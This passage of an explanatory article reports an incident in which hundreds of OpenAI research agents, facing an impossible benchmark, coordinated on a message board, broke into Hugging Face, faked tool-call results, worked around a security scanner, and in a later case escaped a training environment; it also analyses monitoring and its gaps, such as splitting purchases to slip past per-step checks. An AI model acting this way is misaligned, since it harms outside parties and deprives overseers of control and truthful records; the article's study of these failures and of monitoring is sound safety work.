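One agent's refusal couldn't stop the other 700. Agents could sometimes restrain each other with vetoes, but they couldn't give permission on behalf of OpenAI or Hugging Face. A clear way to report problems to a person might have helped, since one report could have exposed the whole operation, though nobody has shown that these agents would have made one.

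### How this differs from a premature accusation

As in the detective game, the agents relied on unchecked claims in a shared channel. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without completing their tasks. But they believed a false and very important claim that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw.

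OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have received perfect scores just by submitting the flags. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around the nonexistent check. The agents had inferred that it existed from the published ExploitGym paper, and those on the board passed the belief on to newcomers. Their agreement added no evidence because they were all relying on the same paper.

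This mistake wasn't a premature action in the sense used here, because no agent in the group had the missing fact. If the mistake had been corrected, the agents would have cheated successfully and perhaps left Hugging Face alone. A monitor that only checks facts could therefore have prevented some of the damage, but it wouldn't have addressed the agents' lack of permission.

The two problems also differ in timing, since a detective who accuses too early should have kept investigating, while an agent with an impossible task should have stopped and said so. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. Telling an agent with an impossible task to wait and gather more information could give it more time to look for a way around its restrictions.

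### What the agents wanted, and why

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for solutions and other benchmark material. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

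The researchers had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. 97 agents sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate.

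Both reports support the idea that impossible tasks were a cause. OpenAI also cites the models' persistence and the influence of messages from other agents. In a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became much more common. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds.

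This explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's review of its own training. A rising rate also doesn't prove that the training caused the attack. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point to the scoring, which gave an agent the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. If an honest attempt is certain to fail, even a 1% chance of cheating undetected raises the expected score. But a test score doesn't retrain a model, so this incentive probably matters most if the model learned to respond to similar scoring during training.

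### What the outside investigation could verify

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, including the agents' reasoning. They traced a sample of messages back to their authors and estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own side, so the evidence that the break-in happened doesn't depend on OpenAI alone.

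The account of the agents' motives is less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents falsified their records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked the result of a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers received. A monitor that reads falsified results may miss what an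 agent did.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a different problem. The post describes a model for long-running tasks that took unwanted actions during limited internal use, in one case deliberately working around a security scanner. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

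Suppose an agent in the factory may spend up to $1,000 without asking. It could buy a $5,000 machine in six parts, and a monitor that checks each purchase separately would approve them all. OpenAI's method, trajectory-level monitoring, looks at what the actions are leading to. Such a monitor could detect that the six parts make one machine and that the agent never asked permission to buy it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added this monitoring, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and gave users more visibility and control. It also turned the observed failures into new tests, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the developer's own observation about several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the monitor contributed. Measuring its contribution would require its detection and false-alarm rates, ideally from runs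 labelled by someone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report says the company was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research workloads such as ExploitGym. The agents in the July attack often wrote openly about what they were doing, so the same monitoring might have worked well if OpenAI had applied it to these runs. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

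In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made these assessments, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either system. Even a 1% rate would leave people with 200 false alarms to deal with for every 20,000 good runs.

### Changes and later incidents

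OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model with access to tools. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

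SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI apologised on September 28 because its models had entered Australian government websites without permission during training in June. The number of affected institutions rose from four to five in October. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, and plans to resume both once stricter safeguards are ready.

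California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

The complaint also alleges that on September 20, an agent escaped its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. This may be the most informative test of the new monitoring so far. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this account is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, but the response still took far longer than OpenAI's 30-minute target. Stopping runs automatically would close that gap, but it would also end some good runs when the monitor is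 wrong.
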